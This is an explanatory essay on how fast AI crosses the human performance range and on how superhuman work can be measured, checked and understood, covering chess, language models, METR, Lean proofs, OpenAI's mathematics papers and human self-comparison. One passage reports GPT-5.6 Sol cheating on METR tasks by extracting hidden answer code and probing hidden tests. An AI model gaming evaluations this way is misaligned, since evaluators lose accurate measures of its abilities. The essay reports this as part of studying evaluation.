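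The figure for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs, covers only the top of the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases but cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes. In late 2016, a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, although the two dates are twenty years apart. Either is a long time to go from slightly worse than a specialist to slightly better.

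ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the exception. A program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the bottom of the human range at 81%, the median score of five people asked to try the task. It puts the top at 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had trained for it. Programs passed the bottom in 2012 and the top in 2015. Few people practise sorting photographs, so the true human range may be wider than this small sample suggests.

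Three of the six tasks are board games and a fourth is a video game, which makes Yudkowsky look more wrong than he may have been. He predicted that AI would take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross it quickly. Chess shows the opposite, but mice can't play chess, so there was hardly any range below the human beginner for programs to cross. Animals do recognise objects, and on that task, the only everyday perceptual one on the list, programs took more than 14 years to reach an untrained person and then three to pass a trained one. This fits his prediction, but it is a single case with a very small human sample.

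Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) predates most of these studies. It adds the example of backgammon, where AI took about two decades to cross the human range. Grace knew of fewer clear cases that took years instead of decades, and the most obvious were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She argued that if general ability consists of many narrow skills that cross the human range slowly and at different times, general ability should cross it slowly too.

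Grace also gave a reason to expect the reverse. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled, but human brains may gain far more from size. Doubling brain volume would be an increase of about seven standard deviations. Since the correlation between volume and intelligence is roughly one third, that would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess ability, the gain would be about 300 points. The human chess range is about 2,100 points wide, so a program that scaled like a brain would cross it in seven doublings, while one that scaled like a chess engine would need between 35 and 70. She called each step of this calculation problematic, but it still shows how the same human range could take decades for one kind of AI and a few years for another.

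### Language models since 2022

Language models have crossed the human range faster than chess programs did, but more slowly than Yudkowsky expected. In an online exchange in 2025, he conceded that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that the time was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Some of his defenders argue that the delay is specific to language models. Learning from human writing brings these models to a roughly human level quickly, but progress then slows because writing by exceptionally able people is scarce. On this view, other kinds of AI might not slow down there.

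General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives a similar figure, about five years. It builds on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on one scale, so that they can compare models that never took the same test. The lab added groups of people to the calculation as if they were models. "Skilled generalists" have advanced education in a field other than the one being tested, "domain experts" are mostly specialists with doctorates, and "top performers" are people such as Olympiad gold medallists.

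| Group | Score | When the best AI reached it | Months after the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | 14 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | 15 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) | 29 |

The whole crossing takes 58 months, or just under five years. The last step takes about twice as long as the others because it is about twice as wide. AI gains a steady 0.07 points or so a month only because the lab drew a straight line through the leading models' scores and took the dates from it. Yudkowsky says that AI arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. On that view, the crossing would take about three years.

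At this pace, a description such as "as good as a specialist" goes out of date quickly. In early 2024, the best AI did about as well on technical tests as an educated outsider, but 15 months later that comparison was out of date. In chess, a similar description could stay accurate for much of a career.

The lab's 95% interval for the last date, May 2027 to March 2028, does not include the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. That uncertainty is large because their score depends on two results, one from the best player of a geography game and one from a gold medallist who got 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The other groups also have few scores, and human baselines have general flaws as well.

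The single scale also works only because the lab removed eight of 38 tests, mostly puzzles and common-sense questions that people find easy and AI has done badly on. With those tests included, average humans ranked above domain experts. Researchers had mainly given the easy tests to ordinary people and the hard ones to specialists, so the calculation rated ordinary people as highly able for answering questions that AI had got wrong. A reader objected that AI clearly hadn't passed the average human, because the average human still has a job. The lab replied that it was comparing scores on technical tests, and that real experts had scored below the leading models on them.

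In a second model, completed at the end of August 2026, the lab replaced the single ability with four. Each person or AI system has abilities θ₁ to θ₄. Each test has weights *a*₁ to *a*₄ for how much it draws on them, a difficulty *b*, and a score *g* that someone could get by guessing. Then

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *b*),

where *S* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty. On an exam with four options per question, *g* is 0.25, so a test-taker whose abilities match the difficulty should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

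On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best AI was above every human group. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates had scored 43.3% and the best model 80.9%. Every model on this scale since 2023 had been above the human groups, though the lab suspects that such tests measure recall of a whole field more than the ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, AI was probably above average humans and about level with skilled generalists, but below experts. The lab projected that it would match experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. On long practical tasks, such as repairing software, AI was just reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the lab expected it to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. Little can be concluded about current AI on the fourth ability, answering older question sets, because nobody had run its main tests on recent models.

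So there was no single crossing time, because AI had crossed the whole human range on one kind of test while it was still partway across on others. The lab's dates for the unfinished crossings are fragile, since it had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test. To get a stable answer, it had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of an AI model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of its ten runs gave a different answer, in which AI was about to pass every human group on practical tasks but was still below average humans on puzzles. The human groups also changed between the two models, with the gold medallist counted as a top performer in the first and a domain expert in the second.

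OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since the lab finished its second model, so some of that model's dates may already be too late. If Noam Brown, who was judging his own company's model, is right about GPT-6.2 Astra, AI passed the top performers in some domains nearly a year before October 2027. AI seems less advanced at practical work. GPT-6 Astra is unreliable on the chores in ShellBench, which is hard to reconcile with the second model's minority answer that AI was about to pass every human group on such tasks.

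## Measuring, checking and understanding work beyond human ability

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab could compare the best model with specialist chemists because both had answered the same questions and somebody knew the right answers. Such comparisons may stop working, because a test can become too easy to show how far a machine is ahead of people, and on some questions no person knows the right answer.

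People looking at a machine's work may want to measure how able the system is, check whether a particular result is right, or understand why it is right well enough to explain it or use the idea elsewhere. A patient whose pain has gone can check that the treatment worked without understanding why, but she learns almost nothing from her recovery about how her doctor compares with other doctors.

### How researchers collect human baselines

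To collect a human baseline, researchers recruit people, give them the test and record their scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's.

These details can change the result. If a model can search a library of papers while answering laboratory questions, but biologists must answer from memory, the gap in scores partly reflects the model's access to the library. Biologists who are paid the same fee whatever they score may also give up on a hard question sooner than they would at work.

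Small samples are unlikely to include the top performers in a field, so "better than the best human" can mean better than the best of a handful of volunteers. If researchers test five people drawn at random from a profession, the chance that at least one is in its top 1% is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With forty people the chance is about 33%, and raising it to 95% takes roughly 300. The ImageNet comparison relied on five untrained people and two trained ones.

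*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to leave out the human baseline if they explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible. They should then offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts.

### When people stop being useful opponents

Even a perfect human baseline would be of little use for measuring systems far above it. Under the chess formula behind Arena's ratings, a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If a grandmaster plays two engines, one rated 800 points above her and the other 1,200 points above her, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.0099, against the weaker engine and 1/(1 + 10³), or about 0.001, against the stronger one.

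In a hundred games, that is about one point against the weaker engine and a tenth of a point against the stronger. Even if all her points came from wins, she would lose all hundred games to the weaker engine about 37% of the time, and to the stronger about 90% of the time. She could hardly tell from a hundred straight defeats which engine she had been playing. Yet the engines are 400 points apart, so in games between them the stronger would score about nine points out of every ten on average.

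In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 tracking the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been useless. Chess avoided the problem because programs could play one another. Manheim writes that those games are how people know that engines became wildly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue.

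The rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Games between engines therefore can't show how far engines are above people. Measuring that gap requires games between engines and people, which become less informative as the gap grows.

Exams stop distinguishing between the best systems for a similar reason. Suppose system A gets 99.5% of a certain kind of question right and system B gets 99.9%. On an exam with 100 such questions, A has a 61% chance of full marks and B has a 90% chance, so they would both get full marks more than half the time. Yet B makes only a fifth as many mistakes, which would matter a great deal if the two systems were filling prescriptions. An exam with 10,000 questions would show the difference, with about 50 mistakes for A and 10 for B, but only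 if the answer key were almost perfect. If the key were wrong on one question in 200, a system that was always right would score 99.5%.

AI companies respond to saturation by looking for harder questions. OpenAI began testing its models on more unsolved mathematical problems after the models had saturated its existing benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

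### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it seems to escape saturation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently it completes each one. From these results METR estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a two-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, and that the model may finish much sooner.

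A simple curve shows how the estimate works. Let *t* be the time a task takes a person and *h* the model's horizon. Then

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This has the same shape as the chess formula, with the task in place of the opponent and human working time in place of its rating.

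It also fails in a similar way. With *k* = 1, two hypothetical models with horizons of 16 and 160 hours would succeed on 94% and 99% of one-hour tasks, so short tasks barely separate them. On eight-hour tasks, they would succeed 67% and 95% of the time. In a test with ten eight-hour tasks, that is a difference of about three successes, so a dispute over three attempts could erase a tenfold difference in horizon.

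Something like this happened in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests for scoring its program. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

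| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

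METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. To find out that a task takes a skilled person three months, someone has to pay that person for three months, or else guess. A task that nobody can do has no human working time. The time horizon therefore suits what Vinge called weak superhumanity, where a machine does a competent engineer's work faster or for longer, but it can't measure kinds of work that engineers can't do.

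### Scoring without a human baseline

Outside games, contests between AI systems rarely have a clear winner. Arena's ratings depend on people's votes, so the ratings become unreliable once people can no longer tell which answer is better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many existing tests instead. It uses the method that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab borrowed for its comparison of human groups. If an old model and a newer one both took one test, and the newer one and the latest both took a harder test, the index can compare the old model with the latest. No person needs to take any of the tests. But the method can't separate two models that get everything right, so the index works only while somebody keeps writing harder tests and providing correct answers to them.

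Tests made of unsolved problems don't require a person who already knows the answers. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, has 68 such problems, all posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). An AI system gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

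*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports how five models did on a test made up of problems that no human had solved when it began, so the human score started at zero. Four of the models also scored zero. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and one for $247. The test couldn't rank the other four because it was too hard for them, the opposite of the problem with a saturated exam. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved problem 1 in two out of four attempts, which suggests that the result of a single attempt depends a good deal on luck.

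A score of zero may also mean that a model had the right idea but couldn't write it in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the original proof could cite a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

This kind of test also becomes less useful as its problems are solved. By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI can leave the solved problems out of its comparisons, but the test gets smaller each time.

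Measurement also still depends on human judgement. Bloom picked problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced them. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort its own collection of unsolved problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Without such judgements, the fact that a problem is unsolved is weak evidence that it is difficult, since many of Erdős's problems had attracted little attention and proved easy once someone tried them.

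A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, whose website listed the problems, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

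### What people can check

People can often check work that they could not have done. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes patience, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. As long as checking is this much easier than solving, people can benefit from systems far more able than they are without having to trust them.

Games are the simplest case, because the rules determine who has won. Formal proofs are almost as simple to check. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and judge whether the result matters.

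Translation mistakes can be small. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translated it into Lean and left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove the Lean version by giving 2 as a counterexample. The kernel would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

Epoch AI takes precautions against bad translations and cheating. Bloom reviewed the statements that AI had translated for the test. A program called Comparator then confirms that the model proved the identical statement, used only permitted assumptions and wrote a proof that the kernel accepts. People still have to trust a few pieces of software and Bloom's reading of the statements, but that is much less than having to trust the model.

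In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids always behave well. The written paper came with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two different proofs. If so, the computer check does not cover the proof that mathematicians have been reading.

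Testing computer code provides less assurance than checking a proof in Lean. A test suite covers a limited number of cases, and a program can pass them all and still fail on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour points to a second weakness. A model that finds out what the tests contain can write a program that passes them without solving the task.

In other fields, people can check work only by its outcomes. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which he says now have fewer accidents than human drivers. People can tell that the cars are safer than human drivers by counting accidents. But the cars must obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

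His medical examples are harder to check. Suppose an AI detects a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan. If researchers grade it against doctors' diagnoses, they will count this as a mistake and mark the system down for outperforming the doctors. Someone could look up the same patients a year later, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If the AI recommended a drug that doctors believed was harmful, they would refuse to give it, and nobody would find out whether the AI was right.

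A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, so Manheim's conclusion that in most fields people won't know when AI becomes superhuman is too strong for treatments. If a new treatment raised survival from 80% to 90%, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have roughly four chances in five of detecting it. His argument applies to the step before the trial, because the doctors and ethics committees who have to approve it would be using the judgement that the AI had surpassed.

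Advice on strategy or policy often cannot be tested in a trial. A government that asks an AI whether to break up a large bank can make the decision only once. If a recession follows, it might have been worse without the advice, and economists will probably still disagree years later about whether the advice helped. They can check the AI's argument for errors of fact or logic, but they may find none in a weak argument, and a strong argument may rely on a judgement that none of them shares.

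The government could instead ask the AI for several hundred short-term forecasts, on inflation or election results, and trust its advice on the bank if most of them came true. People often choose human advisers this way. The method assumes that someone who is good at one thing is good at related things, which has repeatedly been false of recent AI systems. An excellent record on short-term forecasts would be some evidence of good judgement about the bank, but weaker evidence than the same record would be for a person.

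### Proofs that people have not understood

Checking AI's work has gone furthest in mathematics, so that is the best field in which to see whether checking leads to understanding. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed answers to some famous questions, including one about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

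Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious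 ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. How to score the model's hundreds of successes depends on whether its failures were on similar problems or on much harder ones. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had thought of some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the number of solved problems is an even weaker guide to how the model would do on problems that people choose.

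Human reference points still helped mathematicians say how impressive the results were, even when they had trouble reading them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one result, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Before the release, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had described AI as progressing within a year from a mediocre doctoral student to an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

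Some mathematicians did have trouble reading the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the ones he looked at, which he said were better at citing other people's work.

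The Navier–Stokes solution is the clearest case of a result that people can be nearly certain of without understanding it. Mathematicians had good reason to study the solution because it had a Lean proof, and two months later they were still trying to understand how it worked. OpenAI later claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders can neither be certain of this result nor understand it, because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

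People can use a result they don't understand. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed some technical difficulties from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. He thought it was good that the problem was solved, but said the way it was solved put everything in a very strange position.

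Kim's position is like that of an engineer who uses a theorem without having read its proof, except that the engineer can ask a mathematician who has. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London argues that mathematics was never only about proving results, and that knowing why something is true is as important as knowing that it is. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describes a practical worry as well. The ideas in a proof usually help mathematicians to solve other problems, but only if they can follow those ideas.

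None of this shows that the proofs are beyond human understanding. Some of the manuscripts are badly written, and mathematicians had only had weeks to read hundreds of them. Length is also a poor guide to whether people can understand a proof. Epoch AI's example had 1.2 million lines of Lean, but most of them filled a gap in a library, and the original argument was 18 pages long. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques had solved other important problems within days of one earlier AI solution, so at least some of these ideas do spread.

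OpenAI has left most of the work of explaining its system's results to others. When it released ten results in August 2026, it said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system had generated the arguments, and that the company hoped mathematicians would place them in context and "bring the ideas behind them to life". After the October release, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and said that future papers would have better explanations and citations, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

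### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They wanted to know whether it had ideas that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. When it considers a move, it also explores possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers looked for a pattern *v*, another list of numbers, that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation as in the rejected ones:

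*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Many patterns satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose numbers had the smallest sum, ignoring signs. This tends to set most of the numbers to zero, leaving a simple pattern that they treated as a candidate concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

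To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers also compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players, and kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce more accurately than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

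Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations from the same positions. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not say which player got which scores.

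| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on few positions. Three players saw 12 positions in each test and the fourth saw 16, so they got five, three, two and one more answers right. The second set of positions may also have been easier. When the researchers trained the weaker program, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy improved much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have improved partly by learning what kinds of moves AlphaZero generally plays.

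The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, AlphaZero's plan was to move a bishop to attack a square near Black's king, then retreat it as soon as Black pushed a pawn. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it would retreat to. After seeing AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster explained that the detour was clever because the pawn move weakened Black's position and gave White something to attack later. The same player found none of AlphaZero's plans for this concept in the first test and two out of four in the last.

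Attempts to teach another concept, which involved valuing space on the board above material, failed. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in the first test but missed some of the ideas behind it, then chose a different move in the last test. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but rejected it. The researchers thought old habits might be the reason.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people have, but not beyond what they can grasp. Their results support this for the concepts they taught, but are weak evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the researchers kept only the few concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and nobody knows whether an ordinary club player would have learned anything.

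Researchers had sorted through AlphaZero's ideas for the grandmasters and chosen clear examples of each one. Readers of OpenAI's manuscripts mostly lack such help. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results.

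## How people judge themselves when machines outperform them

A mathematician who cannot follow an AI's proof may wonder whether she is still good at mathematics. She and her colleagues can still do everything they could do last year, so whether she feels worse about her ability depends on whom she compares herself with. Psychologists have studied such comparisons since the 1950s, but until recently people could plausibly compare themselves only with other people.

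### Festinger and Tesser

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to find out how good they are at things. They prefer an objective test if there is one, such as whether they can lift a given weight, and otherwise compare themselves with other people. He added that the further someone's ability is from their own, the less they compare themselves with that person. A chess beginner, for example, doesn't compare himself with the masters. This makes sense if people compare themselves in order to learn something, because every other beginner would lose to a master too.

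In Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, from the 1980s, how a comparison feels depends on how well the other person performs, how close the two people are, and how relevant the skill is to one's idea of oneself. If a violinist's sister wins a chess tournament, the violinist can take pride in the win. If the sister wins a violin competition that both of them entered, their closeness makes the loss hurt more. The violinist can then protect her self-regard by practising harder, seeing less of her sister, or deciding that violin competitions don't matter.

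Both theories imply that it should hurt a person when an AI is about as good as she is at a skill central to her identity. If Festinger was right, the hurt should fade once the AI improves so much that she no longer compares herself with it, much as runners don't compare themselves with cars. In Tesser's model, however, a bigger lead isn't enough to relieve the hurt. She also has to care less about the skill or feel less close to the AI, which may be difficult if she works with it all day.

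The example of cars is of limited use because cars differ from runners in almost every way, not only in speed. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, point out that people compare themselves only with someone who seems at least moderately similar. They argue that chatbots qualify, since they converse and produce work that looks human. People might therefore still see a chatbot as a rival when it far outperforms them, even though they would not see a car that way.

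If Festinger was right, the period when people find it painful to compare themselves with AI would last about as long as AI takes to go from the level of weak human performers to beating the best. That took decades in chess and may take about five years for language models. If the period is shorter, more people would go through it at the same time.

### Experiments on rivalry with machines

Reich and Teeny showed people a piece of creative work, telling some that an AI had made it and others that a fellow survey-taker had. Participants then rated how confident they were that they could do better, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each experiment below had about 400 participants. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

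| Work shown | Confidence if "by an AI" | Confidence if "by a person" | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |

People were more willing to compete with a Robert Frost poem when they thought a chatbot had written it. After reading a story, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others. In the caption experiment, people who had seen a supposedly AI-written caption rated their own captions as funnier than the other group did, but three judges who didn't know which group had written each caption found no difference.

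These participants felt better because they thought AI was worse than a person at creative work. The effect was weaker when the task was summarising facts, which people expect AI to do at least as well as a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found high expectations of AI on trivia quizzes with a maximum score of 12 points. On average, people expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points and an AI to beat them by 3.0.

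Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. Two years later, people still underrated AI's creative work but quickly changed their minds once they saw some. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. Other participants said how much they would pay to play each game instead of the plain version it was based on. Two-thirds of the designers also watched an AI design a game by instructing the same agent without human help.

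Amateur designers at first expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals from creative industries expected 17 cents more. Both groups expected to lose once they had read the AI's idea, even before playing its game. They were right to change their minds, since buyers in the first study would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs', a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. If prices follow a bell curve, the AI's game would fetch more in about 59% of random pairings, so the AI was only slightly better than the amateurs.

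Both theories imply that a rival like this should hurt designers, at least if they cared about designing games. After watching the AI, designers took 0.14 standard deviations less pride in the games they then made, enough to move a typical designer from the 50th percentile of pride to about the 44th. They would also pay 0.13 standard deviations less to have their game on a public website. Both results are borderline statistically significant. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant change in how much designers enjoyed the work, or in how much they would pay for a private link to their game or to keep designing.

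Designers who watched the AI felt less pride, even though buyers rated their games as more creative and more polished. The games may have improved because the designers picked up ideas from the AI. No designers watched a better human instead, so the experiment cannot show whether being outperformed by a machine hurts pride more or less than being outperformed by a person.

HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), a post from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined tying with or losing to a person or an AI in a poker tournament. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. Overall, they preferred the AI, but if it had beaten them, they trusted it much less and even thought it less competent. The post attributes this to envy and self-doubt, and cites Tesser's idea that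 people withdraw from someone who outdoes them. It gives no effect sizes, and its reported results cover how people saw the opponent, not how they saw themselves.

Actually losing to a machine can also lower people's confidence. The Cornell Daily Sun's *When It's Humans Versus Robots, People Don't Like to Lose* (2019) reports this effect in people who did worse than a robot in a contest. But some people respond by trying harder. *Machine vs human IQ test*, a popular summary from Such Science, describes research in which people did better on an IQ test when they believed a computer was beating them.

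Some people hardly treat machines as rivals. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a study of daily step counts, one participant struggled to feel competitive with an AI partner because "it doesn't literally walk or run". Participants paired with another person kept up higher step counts than those with one of the two kinds of AI partner, and step counts in both AI groups stayed closer to the control group's than the human pairs' did. *How Does Collective Self-esteem Influence Confrontational Behaviors and Emotional Responses*, a preprint on competition with AI, starts from the observation that people feel less aroused and less threatened when their opponent is a computer.

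The AI walking partner failed as a rival because it made no effort, not because it was too good. This suggests that people can stop comparing themselves with a machine long before it is far ahead, if they have reason to think the contest isn't real. They may also look for such reasons. In three experiments, the psychologists Shepperd and Taylor found that people who expected an unflattering comparison with someone exaggerated that person's advantages so much that the comparison no longer seemed fair. A lawyer outperformed by a chatbot can point out that it was trained on far more judgments than she could ever read, which is a better reason to call the comparison unfair than most people in those experiments had.

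None of these experiments varied only the size of the AI's lead, so they don't directly test whether a huge lead brings relief. Go and chess offer better evidence, because people have played both for years alongside programs they cannot beat.

### Go after AlphaGo

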